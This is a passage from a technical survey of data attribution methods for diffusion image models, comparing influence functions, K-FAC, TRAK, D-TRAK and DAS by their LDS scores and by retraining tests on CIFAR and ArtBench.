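Zheng and colleagues tested both forms of gradient similarity on generated images, averaging the gradients over 100 noise levels. On CIFAR-2, their set of 5,000 cars and horses, the dot product had an LDS of 4.0% and the cosine 3.9%. TRAK, which includes an approximate curvature matrix, reached 15.9% with gradients of the same loss. On 5,000 paintings in two styles, the dot product scored 10.2%, the cosine 10.7% and TRAK 20.0%. TracInCP scored 3.7% on CIFAR-2, no better than the single dot product, but 13.9% on the paintings.

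### Outliers and images the model has already learned

A known fault of influence functions is that a training image the model fits badly gets a large score for almost any query, because its gradient is large. Barshan and colleagues measured this on a CIFAR-10 classifier. They found the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images and got only 4,869 different images out of a possible 50,000. The classifier gave the labels of these images an average probability of 0.511, so many of them were atypical or mislabelled.

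Their correction starts from a different question: which training image changes the query loss most if the parameters may move only a fixed small distance? The answer is the image with the largest relative influence, ignoring its sign:

$$\tau_i^{\theta\text{-rel}} = \frac{q^\top H^{-1} g_i}{\|H^{-1} g_i\|}$$

Apart from the constant $\|q\|$, this is the cosine between the query gradient and the parameter change that image $i$ causes. Another version limits the change in the model's losses instead of its parameters:

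$$\tau_i^{\ell\text{-rel}} = \frac{q^\top H^{-1} g_i}{\sqrt{g_i^\top H^{-1} g_i}}$$

This version uses the Fisher information matrix in place of $H$. When Barshan and colleagues ranked by relative influence instead, they retrieved an average of 26,430 different training images across the same 10,000 test images, with an average probability of 0.928.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, approach the fault from the other end. The gradient shrinks along with the training loss, so an image that the model fits almost perfectly gets a score near zero, however much the model owes to it. A group of similar images makes this worse, because its members lower each other's loss. The twenty lighthouse photographs from the previous section would suffer in this way. Renormalised influence divides by the length of the image's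 own gradient:

$$\tau_i^{\text{renorm}} = \frac{q^\top H^{-1} g_i}{\|g_i\|}$$

The same reasoning applies to diffusion models, because the gradient of the denoising loss is the prediction error multiplied by the derivative of the prediction. But the noise in an image is never fully predictable, so the error rarely gets close to zero.

The table lists every score for images A and B and for an outlier, C. The gradient of C is (30, 10), which points the same way as A's but is ten times as long.

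| Score | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 4 | 2 | 40 | C |
| Cosine | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.89 | A and C |
| Influence function | 1.3 | 2 | 13 | C |
| Relative influence, parameter limit | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 | A and C |
| Relative influence, loss limit | 0.94 | 1 | 0.94 | B |
| Renormalised influence | 0.41 | 1 | 0.41 | B |

All three corrections stop C from ranking first on length alone, but they rank A and B differently, so the choice of divisor affects the ranking.

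It is also doubtful whether the correction helps to answer the counterfactual question, because dividing by length discards information about how much an image changed the model. Barshan and colleagues wanted examples that would explain a prediction to a user, and a strange image that turns up for every query is useless for that. But such an image may have changed the model a lot. When they deleted the top-ranked image for each of 100 handwritten digits and retrained a simple classifier, deleting the images chosen by plain influence changed the parameters and the losses about ten times as much as deleting those chosen by relative influence.

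The diffusion results fit this. Zheng and colleagues report an LDS of 15.9% for relative influence and 14.7% for renormalised influence on CIFAR-2, against TRAK's 15.9%. On the two styles of painting, all three methods were within 0.3 points. Zheng's and Lin's groups both used the version with the parameter limit and put TRAK's compressed gradients and approximate curvature into the formulas, because computing the exact Hessian was infeasible. Their results therefore apply to these adaptations rather than the original methods.

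### Making the curvature matrix manageable

Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained networks with 38.3 million parameters on small photographs. The Hessian of such a network would have about $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ entries and take up nearly 6 petabytes, and it would still have to be inverted. The researchers use two approximations to make the method feasible.

The generalised Gauss–Newton matrix (GGN) removes the second derivatives of the network. For a squared error, the Hessian is a sum of two terms. One contains only the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of first derivatives of the predicted noise with respect to the parameters. The other multiplies the prediction error by the network's second derivatives. The GGN keeps only the Jacobian term:

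$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[\,2\,J^\top J\,\big]$$

The average is over training images, noise levels and noise draws. The approximation is exact if the network is linear in its parameters. The omitted term also averages to zero if the model predicts the mean noise correctly for every noisy image. $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, so a little damping always makes it invertible.

Even $J$ is too large to compute in full, because the model has 3,072 outputs for a color image of 32 by 32 pixels. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead add Gaussian noise to the model's own prediction and use the result as an artificial target. Ordinary backpropagation gives the gradient of the error against that target. Averaging the outer product of each gradient with itself over many draws recovers $G$ up to a constant factor.

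TRAK's implicit curvature matrix has a similar form but uses the real training gradients, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i g_i^\top$. Its rank can't exceed the number of training images. With 5,000 images and 38.3 million parameters, nearly all of its eigenvalues are zero, which is one reason damping matters so much for TRAK.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) then makes $G$ small enough to store. It treats each layer of the network separately and ignores curvature that links different layers. Within a layer, let $a$ be the vector of inputs and $b$ the gradient at the layer's outputs. The gradient of the weights is the product of $a$ and $b$, so the layer's block of $G$ is an average of Kronecker products, in which every entry of one matrix multiplies the whole of the other. K-FAC replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages:

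$$\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes bb^\top\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[bb^\top\big]$$

The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so only the two small matrices need inverting. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the full block has 69 billion entries, while the two factors together have about 524,000. This factorization assumes that the sizes of inputs and output gradients are unrelated. EK-FAC refines it by keeping the factors' directions but measuring the curvature along each one again.

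Storage for the inverse across the whole network falls to 1.57 gigabytes. Computing the factors took 3.5 hours on one A100 GPU for 5,000 images and 35 hours for 50,000. The training gradients for 200 queries then took another 35 minutes for the smaller set and nearly 6 hours for the larger one. TRAK needed about 1.5 and 15 hours for its training gradients, so it was faster, but by less than a factor of ten.

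### Results against retrained models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested K-FAC influence (with the EK-FAC refinement) on CIFAR-2, on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and on ArtBench, a set of 50,000 paintings in ten styles. They drew 100 random halves of each CIFAR dataset and 50 of ArtBench, and trained five models on each half. Using 200 generated images per dataset as queries, they compared K-FAC influence with CLIP similarity, TRAK and D-TRAK, a variant of TRAK by Zheng and colleagues that takes gradients of a function other than the denoising loss.

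The table gives the LDS, in percent, for predicting the denoising loss. Scores in brackets use a default damping value from earlier work, and the others use the best value found in a search.

| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 5.3 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| TRAK | 10.3 (1.3) | 8.9 (5.2) | 9.8 (7.5) |
| D-TRAK | 20.9 (0.1) | 15.4 (0.9) | 13.8 (1.0) |
| K-FAC influence | 26.7 (26.2) | 22.6 (20.4) | 16.9 (16.0) |
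| One retrained model | 50.3 | 41.2 | 21.3 |

The figures in brackets may matter more, because choosing the best damping requires hundreds of retrained models, and anyone who had those could measure effects directly. Without that search, D-TRAK's advantage over CLIP similarity disappears, while K-FAC influence loses at most about two points.

The choice between $G$ and TRAK's matrix explains little of the gain. With EK-FAC applied to both, the LDS on CIFAR-2 was 26.7% for $G$ and 25.2% for a matrix based on the real noise targets. Leaving out the EK-FAC refinement had a larger effect, lowering the LDS from 26.7% to 20.6%. The LDS also depended on how K-FAC handles layers that apply the same weights at many positions in an image. Summing over the positions before forming the factors gave only 18.8%.

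The last row of the table is not a ceiling. It comes from training a single model on each subset and using its loss to predict the average loss of the five, so it contains the noise of one random seed. If $\lambda$ is again the ratio of seed variance to subset variance, not the damping, such a model should correlate with the average of five others at

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\lambda)(1+\lambda/5)}}$$

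Solving for $\lambda$ gives about 1.9 for CIFAR-2, 2.8 for CIFAR-10 and 7.7 for ArtBench, so perfect scores would reach roughly 85%, 80% and 63%. This rough calculation suggests that the 16.9% on ArtBench is much further from the best possible result than it appears when compared with the 21.3% beneath it.

The removal test was less decisive. For each of five generated images, Mlodozeniec and colleagues deleted the top-ranked 2% or 10% of training images and retrained. Deleting 10% of CIFAR-2 raised the loss on the generated image by 0.0044 with K-FAC influence, 0.0037 with D-TRAK, 0.0031 with TRAK and 0.0022 with random deletion. The standard errors were 0.0005 or 0.0006. On CIFAR-10, D-TRAK did slightly better than K-FAC influence at 2% and equally well at 10%. Mlodozeniec and colleagues write that K-FAC influence consistently picked more influential images, but five generated images are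 too few to distinguish it from D-TRAK.

### When the loss stands in for an image's probability

In a copyright dispute, the natural output function is the probability that the model generates the disputed image. Diffusion models don't give this probability directly, and its gradient is even harder to obtain. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore tried substitutes, chiefly the denoising loss and a lower bound on the log-probability. Both sum the same errors across noise levels but weight them differently.

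Unexpectedly, the gradient of the plain denoising loss predicted changes in the likelihood bound better than the gradient of the bound itself. On CIFAR-2, the LDS was 27.1% with the loss gradient and 13.6% with the bound gradient. On CIFAR-10, it was 15.4% and 10.4%. For models trained on a version of CIFAR-2 with slightly randomised pixel values, the loss gradient also better predicted changes in the log-probability itself, with an LDS of 21.6% compared with 10.1% for the bound gradient.

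When the loss is broken down by noise level, gradients from noisier images often predict changes at lower noise better than the gradients computed at that lower noise level, and it is still unclear why. For the loss at $t = 50$, the gradient at $t = 50$ had an LDS of 12.0%, while the gradient at $t = 200$ had 18.5%. The reverse did not hold, as the gradient at $t = 50$ had an LDS of only 3.1% for the loss at $t = 200$.

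The results got worse when Mlodozeniec and colleagues repeated the test with a random half of the images at half weight instead of removing them, although this gentler change should have helped if the trouble came from deleting too much data at once. For noise levels up to $t = 200$, the correct gradients had correlations slightly below zero. Seed noise may explain part of this, since smaller changes are harder to tell apart from it, but the retrained models still agreed with one another fairly well at most of these levels.

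Influence functions also often got the direction of the effect wrong. They predicted that removing a random half of the data would lower the loss on a generated image about as often as raise it, but the loss nearly always rose. The even split follows from assuming that the model has converged. At an optimum the training gradients add up to zero, so the scores do too. Because the formula is linear, its prediction for removing one half is exactly the negative of its prediction for removing the other, so it cannot predict that the loss will rise in both cases.

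The predicted changes were also too large. By contrast, removing half of the values in the one-parameter example gives a prediction half as large as the true change, and earlier work on classifiers also found underestimates. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest that the cause may be their approximation of the curvature or the stability of diffusion models under changes in their data. Neither error affects the LDS, because it is a rank correlation.

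That stability is a problem for data attribution in general. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained two models on separate sets of CIFAR-10 images and compared their log-probabilities for the same generated images. The correlation was 0.82 when each model had 10 training images, 0.98 with 500 and 1.00 with 5,000. The likelihood bound and the denoising loss converged in the same way. Removing even half of a large training set therefore hardly changes the probability of an ordinary generated image, and an LDS on such data depends on how very small differences are ranked. The correlations describe generated images in general and do not rule out exceptions, such as an image the model has memorised. Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend influence functions for exploring a model and curating its data, but do not consider them accurate enough for copyright cases.

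## TRAK and its versions for diffusion models

K-FAC makes influence functions practical to compute by simplifying the curvature matrix layer by layer. TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) instead randomly projects the gradients to fewer dimensions, so that the whole matrix is small enough to invert. Park and colleagues designed it for classifiers and other models that output a single number. Three later methods adapt it to diffusion models, and one of them, surprisingly, works better with a different gradient from the one the theory calls for.

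### The algorithm

For a classifier, the output function $f$ is the log-odds of the correct class, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. TRAK treats $f$ as linear in the parameters near the trained values. The network then behaves like a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients instead of pixels, and statisticians have had a formula for leave-one-out effects in logistic regression since 1981. The algorithm applies a simplified version of that formula:

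1. Train $M$ models, each on a random subset of the training set.
2. For each model, compute the gradient of $f$ for every training image and for the query image.
3. Multiply each gradient by the same random matrix $P$, which has one row per parameter and $k$ columns. The result is a short vector $\phi$ with $k$ entries, typically a few thousand.
4. Stack the training vectors as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$ and form the kernel matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$, which is $k$ by $k$.
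5. Solve the linear system for the query image $x$ and average over the models:

$$\tau_i(x) = \Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\phi_m(x)^\top\big(\Phi_m^\top\Phi_m + \lambda I\big)^{-1}\phi_{m,i}\Big]\cdot\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_m Q_{m,i}\Big]$$

The vector $\phi(x)$ describes how the query's output responds to changes in the parameters, and $\phi_i$ is the direction in which training on image $i$ moves them. The inverse matrix stands in for the inverse curvature and gives less weight to directions that many training images already constrain. $Q_i$ is $1-p_i$, the probability that the model assigns to wrong classes for image $i$. An image that the model classifies with near certainty hardly changes the parameters, so its score is close to zero. The damping term $\lambda I$ is not in the original formula, but the diffusion versions need it. Park and colleagues also set the smallest scores to zero as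 a last step, which helped only for classifiers with more than two classes.

Suppose three training images have the vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the query has (1, 1), every $Q_i$ is 1 and there is no damping. The dot product with the query is 1 for all three images. The kernel matrix has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the TRAK scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The two identical images split the credit that one would have received alone. A similarity score would give both full credit, as with the lighthouse photographs.

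### What the projection preserves

The random matrix approximately preserves the inner products between gradients, up to a common scale, and the scores depend on nothing else. A standard matrix identity makes this visible. Let $K = \Phi\Phi^\top$ be the table of inner products between all pairs of training images, and let $\kappa(x) = \Phi\,\phi(x)$ be the list of inner products between the query and each training image. Leaving out $Q$, the scores from one model are

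$$\tau(x) = (K + \lambda I)^{-1}\kappa(x)$$

The calculation depends on the gradients only through their inner products, so individual parameters no longer appear in it. Park and colleagues give a second justification based on training. When the learning rate is small and the gradients stay roughly constant, changes in a model's outputs during training also depend on the gradients only in this way.

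Projecting gradients to shorter vectors reduces the storage they need. The diffusion model that Zheng and colleagues trained on small photographs has 35.7 million parameters, so storing its gradients for 5,000 images would take about 714 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Projected to 32,768 entries each, the gradients take 0.66 gigabytes. Projection also adds a random error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$ to the cosine between two unrelated gradients, where $k$ is the number of entries. The error is 0.016 for 4,096 entries and 0.006 for 32,768.

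On classifiers, Park and colleagues found that the LDS rose with the projection dimension $k$ and then fell. They suspect that a coarse projection regularises the linear system and so stops it from fitting noise. For diffusion models, Zheng and colleagues saw the LDS rise and level off, and they chose 32,768 dimensions. They also tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 5 million and kept the one with the best LDS. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that D-TRAK scored close to zero with a default value of $\lambda$.

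### What is lost with one model

Two models trained on the same images with different seeds have different gradients, and this difference is noise that does not come from the training data. Averaging over models removes part of it. Training each model on a different subset of the images also helps with redundant images, because some models will be trained on only one copy of a duplicated image.

On a classifier of cats and dogs, Park and colleagues report an LDS of 9.6% with one model and 20.3% with five. The models need not all come from separate runs. On CIFAR-10, 100 checkpoints from five training runs gave 32.9%, compared with 35.5% for 100 independent models. Gradients from partly trained models are also useful. With 100 models, the LDS was 20.4% when training stopped after five passes over the data and 30.8% when it stopped after 25.

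Most diffusion studies nevertheless use a single model, usually the one that generated the images under study. This takes less compute, and somebody investigating a finished generator may have no other choice. When Zheng and colleagues went from one model to eight, with gradients averaged over 100 noise levels, TRAK's LDS for generated images rose from 17.5% to 20.7% on cars and horses, and from 21.3% to 26.5% on paintings in two styles. Using a single model therefore lowers LDS less than it does for the classifier, but the loss is not negligible.

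### One gradient per image

A diffusion model predicts a whole image of noise rather than a single number like a classifier's log-odds, so applying TRAK literally would require a separate gradient for each of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture. In *The Journey, Not the Destination*, Georgiev and colleagues avoid this by observing that a training image affects the model only through the gradient of its own denoising loss, so one gradient per image is enough. If $f$ is also the denoising loss, $Q_i$ is 1 for every image, and the formula becomes an influence function with projected gradients and TRAK's curvature matrix. The earlier LDS figures for TRAK on diffusion models refer to this version.

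For a classifier, the gradient of the loss is $-(1-p)\nabla f$, the gradient of the output multiplied by the remaining error. The original TRAK builds its kernel from $\nabla f$ and keeps the error separate, in $Q$. The shortcut uses the loss as the output function, which mixes the two. Park and colleagues warn against this because the loss is a highly non-linear function of the parameters, so a linear approximation of it is poor.

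In a diffusion model, the same mixing appears in the gradient of the denoising loss, where $J$ is again the Jacobian of the predicted noise $\epsilon_\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta L = 2\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[J^\top(\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon)\big]$$

The factor in brackets is the residual, the part of the noise that the model predicted wrongly.

### Journey-TRAK

Georgiev and colleagues developed Journey-TRAK to find which training images influence each step of generation, rather than to explain the finished image. Generation passes through a series of noisy intermediate images $x_t$, with the step number $t counting down from 1,000 to 0. From any intermediate image, the model could still reach many different final images. Journey-TRAK scores training images by their effect on this range of possible final images.

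Sampling the possible endings would take up to 1,000 network evaluations each, so the method uses a one-step estimate of their average, $\hat{x}_0^t$, which is a blurry preview of the final picture. It adds fresh noise to the preview at level $t$ and measures how well the model removes it:

$$f_t = \sum_{j}\Big\|\epsilon_j - \epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat{x}_0^t + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_j,\; t\big)\Big\|^2$$

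The gradient of $f_t$ replaces the query gradient in TRAK's formula. For the training images, the formula still uses the gradient of the ordinary denoising loss over all noise levels, so these gradients don't need to be recomputed for each new query. Restricting the sum to some pixels gives scores for one part of the picture, such as an object in the foreground.

Georgiev and colleagues studied one generated image of a horse. They stopped the process at various steps, completed the picture many times from each, and had a classifier label the results. The share of horses rose steeply between steps 650 and 500. The training images with the highest scores began to show horses at around step 575. After step 500, the images with the most negative scores showed horses too. By then the picture could no longer become another animal, so the remaining influences probably concerned details such as the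 horse's colour. The same training image can help at an early step and hinder at a later one, which a single score for the finished picture would hide.

The tests used 100 checkpoints for CIFAR-10 and 50 for MS COCO, a set of captioned photographs. In one test, Georgiev and colleagues removed up to 1,000 of the training images that scored highest for step 400, retrained the model, and used the new model only between steps 400 and 300. The set of possible final images changed more than it did when they removed the most similar images instead. This test isolates influence on one part of the generation process, but it starts from an intermediate image made by the original model. A retrained model starting from pure noise would probably produce a somewhat different intermediate image.

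Zheng and colleagues adapted Journey-TRAK to finished images by averaging its scores over 50 generation steps, using a single model. On images of cars and horses, the adapted method had an LDS of 12.2%, compared with 15.9% for ordinary TRAK. They expected the lower score because Journey-TRAK was designed for a different task. The score is only weak evidence of how well it performs that task.

### D-TRAK

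While testing TRAK, Zheng and colleagues found by chance that they could improve the scores by taking gradients of something other than the denoising loss. Their method, D-TRAK, uses the squared size of the predicted noise:

$$L_{\text{square}}(x;\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2, \qquad \phi(x) = P^\top\nabla_\theta L_{\text{square}}(x;\theta)$$

$$\tau_i(x) = \phi(x)^\top\big(\Phi^\top\Phi + \lambda I\big)^{-1}\phi_i$$

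D-TRAK uses the new gradient for the query, the training images and the kernel matrix. The true noise $\epsilon$ is still part of the noisy image $x_t$, but D-TRAK never compares the model's prediction with $\epsilon$. The evaluation still measures the retrained models by their denoising loss.

The table gives the LDS on CIFAR-2, in percent, for one model and 4,096 projected dimensions. Held-out images are real photographs that were not in the training set.

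| Gradient of | Held-out, 1,000 timesteps | Generated, 1,000 timesteps | Generated, 10 timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising loss (TRAK) | 22.42 | 15.46 | 5.14 |
| Likelihood bound | 13.19 | 5.80 | 3.49 |
| Squared size of the prediction (D-TRAK) | 32.37 | 23.94 | 16.20 |
| Length of the prediction | 32.29 | 23.78 | 15.10 |
| Sum of absolute values | 32.35 | 23.82 | 15.75 |
| Average value | 30.39 | 21.48 | 16.76 |
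| Largest absolute value | 22.25 | 15.94 | 3.99 |

The result is hard to reconcile with the derivation of influence functions. Training lowers the denoising loss, so deleting an image removes that image's loss gradient from training, and the retrained models are also scored on the denoising loss. In theory, attribution should therefore use the loss gradient for both the training images and the query. D-TRAK uses it for neither, yet gains 10 percentage points on held-out images and 8.5 on generated ones. With only 10 timesteps, it does slightly better than TRAK with 1,000.

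Zheng and colleagues also tried the squared size of the prediction as the target, ranking the retrained models by it instead of by their loss. Every version of the method failed on this target, with an LDS below 1%. D-TRAK uses the gradient of this squared size but cannot predict changes in it, although it can predict changes in the denoising loss. Zheng and colleagues offer no theoretical explanation and conclude that, for neural networks, a theoretically motivated design is not necessarily better.

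### The Diffusion Attribution Score

In *Diffusion Attribution Score*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation and a new method, DAS. They object to measuring an image's effect by the change in the denoising loss. The loss compares a model's prediction with the true noise, so subtracting one model's loss from another's compares the two models only indirectly.

Take a single pixel whose true noise is 0. If the original model predicts 0.1 and the retrained one predicts −0.1, both have a loss of 0.01 and the difference is zero. The predictions are nevertheless 0.2 apart. DAS aims at the squared distance between the predictions themselves:

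$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \epsilon_{\theta_{-i}}(x_t,t)\big\|^2$$

Here $\theta_{-i}$ are the parameters after retraining without image $i$. Up to a weighting of the noise levels, this distance measures how far apart the two models' image distributions are. Lin, Tao and colleagues estimate it without retraining, in three steps. For simplicity, the formulas below treat the prediction at one noise level as a single number with gradient $g$.

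1. Treat the prediction as linear in the parameters. It then changes by $g(x)^\top(\theta_{-i} - \theta)$.
2. Estimate the new parameters by one step of Newton's method, starting from the trained model and leaving out image $i$. Let $r_i$ be the residual on image $i$ and $G$ the matrix whose rows are the training images' gradients. The step is

$$\theta_{-i} - \theta \approx \frac{(G^\top G)^{-1}g_i\,r_i}{1-h_i}, \qquad h_i = g_i^\top(G^\top G)^{-1}g_i$$

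3. Insert this into the first step, square it, and average over the noise:

$$\tau_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[\left(\frac{g(x)^\top(G^\top G)^{-1}g_i\,r_i}{1-h_i}\right)^2\right]$$

The denominator removes the deleted image's own share of the curvature. In the earlier example of averaging 1, 2, 3 and 10, $h_i$ is 1/4 for the value 10, so the denominator is 3/4. Dividing the influence function's estimate of −1.5 by 3/4 gives the true change of −2. The original TRAK leaves this denominator out because it made little difference for classifiers. The algorithm that Lin, Tao and colleagues print for DAS also leaves it out.

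Squaring makes all DAS scores positive, so they don't distinguish images that made the query more likely from those that made it less likely. It also makes the scores non-additive, which violates an assumption of the LDS. For example, if deleting either of two images shifts a prediction by 0.1 in the same direction, each image has a score of 0.01, and the scores sum to 0.02. But deleting both images shifts the prediction by about 0.2, which is about 0.04 when squared.

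The full formula would need the whole Jacobian at every noise level. To save computation, Lin, Tao and colleagues average gradients and residuals over noise levels and project them as TRAK does. They store one gradient vector per image, which means combining the thousands of predicted values into one number before differentiating, even though they criticise D-TRAK for treating the prediction as a single number. They also tried scoring only the 1,000 training images closest to the query by CLIP similarity and setting the other scores to zero, which lowered the LDS on generated CIFAR-2 images from 29.6% to 23.3%.

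With 100 timesteps and the entire training set, DAS reached 30.7% on generated CIFAR-2 images, compared with 25.7% for D-TRAK. On held-out images, DAS reached 43.1%, compared with 33.7% for D-TRAK.

### Does this explain D-TRAK's gain?

Lin, Tao and colleagues argue that D-TRAK works because it uses the squared size of the prediction, which leaves out the true noise and so comes closer to comparing two models directly. They say D-TRAK performs worse than DAS only because a single number does not capture the direction of the change.

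The one-pixel example is evidence against the first part. Predictions of 0.1 and −0.1 have the same square, so the change in squared size is zero, just like the change in loss. Removing the true noise therefore still doesn't compare the two models' predictions with each other.

A more damaging result comes from an experiment that Zheng and colleagues had already run. They mixed the two gradients using a weight $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

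$$\phi(x) = P^\top\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[2J^\top\big(\eta\,\epsilon_\theta - (1-\eta)\,\epsilon\big)\big]$$

At $\eta = 1$ this is D-TRAK, and at 0.5 it is TRAK, apart from a constant factor. At 0, only the true noise is left in the bracket. The LDS was lowest at 0.5 and rose in both directions, so weighting the Jacobian by the true noise alone works better than weighting it by the residual. If the true noise were the problem, the LDS should have been lowest at 0 and risen steadily towards 1.

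The argument for DAS is also inconsistent, because its LDS figures come from models ranked by denoising loss, the quantity that supposedly misrepresents an image's effect. Lin, Tao and colleagues defend this by arguing that changes in the loss and changes in the prediction put retrained models in the same order. Their proof relies on the error of an optimal denoiser being uncorrelated with any function of the noisy image, which holds on average over all images but not for one fixed query image. And if the two orders were the same, the choice between loss and prediction could not explain why one method beats another.

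Their small experiment suggests that the orders differ. They generated 60 pictures, removed 1,000 random training images for each, retrained, and generated the picture again from the same noise. The pixel distance between the old and new pictures had a correlation of 0.257 with the change in loss and 0.485 with the change in prediction. In two of the five pairs whose pictures differed most, the loss differed by only 0.0007. With 60 pairs, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 0 to 0.48 and 0.26 to 0.66. Still, the experiment supports estimating the change in prediction, which is probably the better target if one cares about the picture. It doesn't explain why D-TRAK is better at predicting the loss.

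The residual is a more likely explanation. A trained model predicts most of the noise correctly, so the residual is small and consists largely of unpredictable noise. Multiplying the Jacobian by the residual gives a vector that depends heavily on the particular noise drawn. The prediction and the true noise are both large and nearly equal, which would explain why either works as a weight. Zheng and colleagues hint at this when they suggest that their alternatives retain more of the Jacobian's information.

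Several of their results fit this explanation. If random noise in the gradients is part of the problem, averaging over more noise levels should help TRAK more than D-TRAK. On generated CIFAR-2 images, D-TRAK's LDS was 3.2 times TRAK's with 10 timesteps, 1.9 times with 100 and 1.5 times with 1,000. TRAK also did better with a checkpoint from earlier in training, when residuals are larger, while D-TRAK did best with the final one. On the paintings, TRAK was about as good as D-TRAK when it used its best checkpoint and 1,000 timesteps. Averaging over eight models also brought their LDS close together on the paintings, at 26.5% for TRAK and 27.2% for D-TRAK. The row for the largest absolute value fits as well, since its gradient uses only one of the 3,072 predicted values at a time and discards the rest of the Jacobian.

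Relative and renormalised influence both correct for the gradient's length, but on CIFAR-2 the first did about as well as TRAK and the second slightly worse, so length is not the problem. If the residual is the cause, it must distort the gradient's direction. Noise is unlikely to be the full explanation either, because a gap of 7 points remained on CIFAR-2 with eight models and 100 timesteps.

On this account, D-TRAK happens to keep the error out of the kernel matrix, as the original TRAK already did. DAS also keeps it out, but restores the residual as a separate factor $r_i$, much like $Q_i$ for classifiers. Its advantage over D-TRAK may therefore come from that factor and not from its new target. One could test this by keeping DAS's kernel and residual but using the ordinary loss gradient for the query, which would estimate the change in loss instead of the distance between predictions.

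## Which scores predict the effect on a single generated image

Looking up the most similar training images takes almost no compute, so anyone choosing a method needs to know how much gradient methods improve on it. Researchers have tested this for single query images, both with the LDS and by deleting the top-ranked images. Gradient methods do better in both tests, but their lead is much larger on the LDS.

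### Predicting the denoising loss

Zheng and colleagues tested similarity scores and gradient methods on the same retrained models for five datasets: CIFAR-2, CIFAR-10, 5,000 celebrity faces from CelebA at 64 by 64 pixels, ArtBench-2 (5,000 paintings in two styles) and ArtBench-5 (12,500 paintings in five styles). The table gives the LDS for generated images, in percent. Both similarity scores are cosines, and the gradient methods use one model and 100 noise levels. The last row comes from Lin, Tao and colleagues.

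| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | ArtBench-2 | ArtBench-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity | 5.4 | 2.6 | −4.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| CLIP similarity | 4.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| Gradient similarity | 3.9 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 10.7 | 8.2 |
| TRAK | 15.9 | 10.3 | 14.7 | 20.0 | 19.5 |
| D-TRAK | 25.7 | 16.1 | 21.5 | 26.5 | 23.9 |
| DAS | 30.7 | 23.7 | 30.7 | 32.3 | 32.8 |

On every dataset, TRAK is 8 to 13 percentage points ahead of the better similarity score, D-TRAK 13 to 20, and DAS 21 to 28.

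Most of this lead comes from the curvature matrix. Gradient similarity, which doesn't use one, does no better than pixel similarity on CIFAR-2 and CIFAR-10. On generated paintings, it scores about two points above CLIP similarity, with a standard deviation of about one point on each score.

TRAK also needs gradients from many noise levels. With only ten, its LDS was 5.8% on CIFAR-2, 2.2% on CIFAR-10 and 7.8% on ArtBench-2, about the same as for the best similarity score on each dataset. D-TRAK's LDS is well above those of the similarity scores even with ten noise levels.

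Similarity scores do worse on generated faces than on real ones. For held-out photographs from CelebA, pixel similarity had an LDS of 6.2% and CLIP similarity 10.9%, compared with −4.4% and 3.0% for generated faces. D-TRAK also fell, but only from 28.7% to 21.5%. Lin, Tao and colleagues saw a similar drop for DAS and suspect that the quality of the generated images causes it, but they did not test this. A test on real photographs can therefore make similarity look more useful than it is for generated images.

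D-TRAK's lead depends on having retrained models to tune its damping. In tests by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, the lead disappeared without that tuning. For users without retrained models, Zheng and colleagues suggest looking at the top-ranked images under different settings or computing the LDS on a smaller benchmark. Choosing by eye would make visual similarity the criterion, favouring settings that retrieve look-alikes.

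In the DAS paper, Lin, Tao and colleagues list the same figures for the older methods as Zheng and colleagues, apart from a few entries in swapped columns, so the paper does not provide a second measurement of how similarity performs. They also say they trained one model per subset on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, whereas Zheng and colleagues say they trained three. If both descriptions are right, the measurements behind the DAS figures were noisier on these two datasets, and DAS's lead there is probably understated.

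A low LDS doesn't prove that a score measures the wrong thing. Zheng and colleagues also estimated each training image's effect from retrained models, as the average loss of the models trained with the image minus the average loss of those trained without it. This difference is close to the quantity that attribution methods try to predict. With 64 models, its LDS on CIFAR-2 was 4.1%, below pixel similarity. With 512 models it reached 13.0%, still less than TRAK achieves with one model. The effect of a single image is so small that even training 512 models doesn't average out the noise.

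Similarity scores can work better when they compare patches instead of whole images. Zhao and colleagues report that their patch-level method, once tuned on retrained models, performs nearly as well as the gradient methods and far better than pixel and CLIP similarity.

### Removing the top-ranked images

The gradient methods rank in the same order in the removal tests of Zheng and colleagues and Lin, Tao and colleagues as they do by LDS. When the teams deleted the 1,000 highest-scoring of the 5,000 CIFAR-2 training images, the median pixel distance between old and new pictures was 5.9 for TRAK, 9.0 for D-TRAK and 10.6 for DAS. On ArtBench-2, where they measured distance between compressed versions of the images, the medians were 168, 188 and 204. The median CLIP similarity between old and new pictures fell in the same order, from 0.94 to 0.88 and 0.83 on CIFAR-2 and from 0.84 to 0.77 and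 0.71 on ArtBench-2. This assumes that Lin, Tao and colleagues mixed up the dataset names for DAS, as the order of their other figures suggests.

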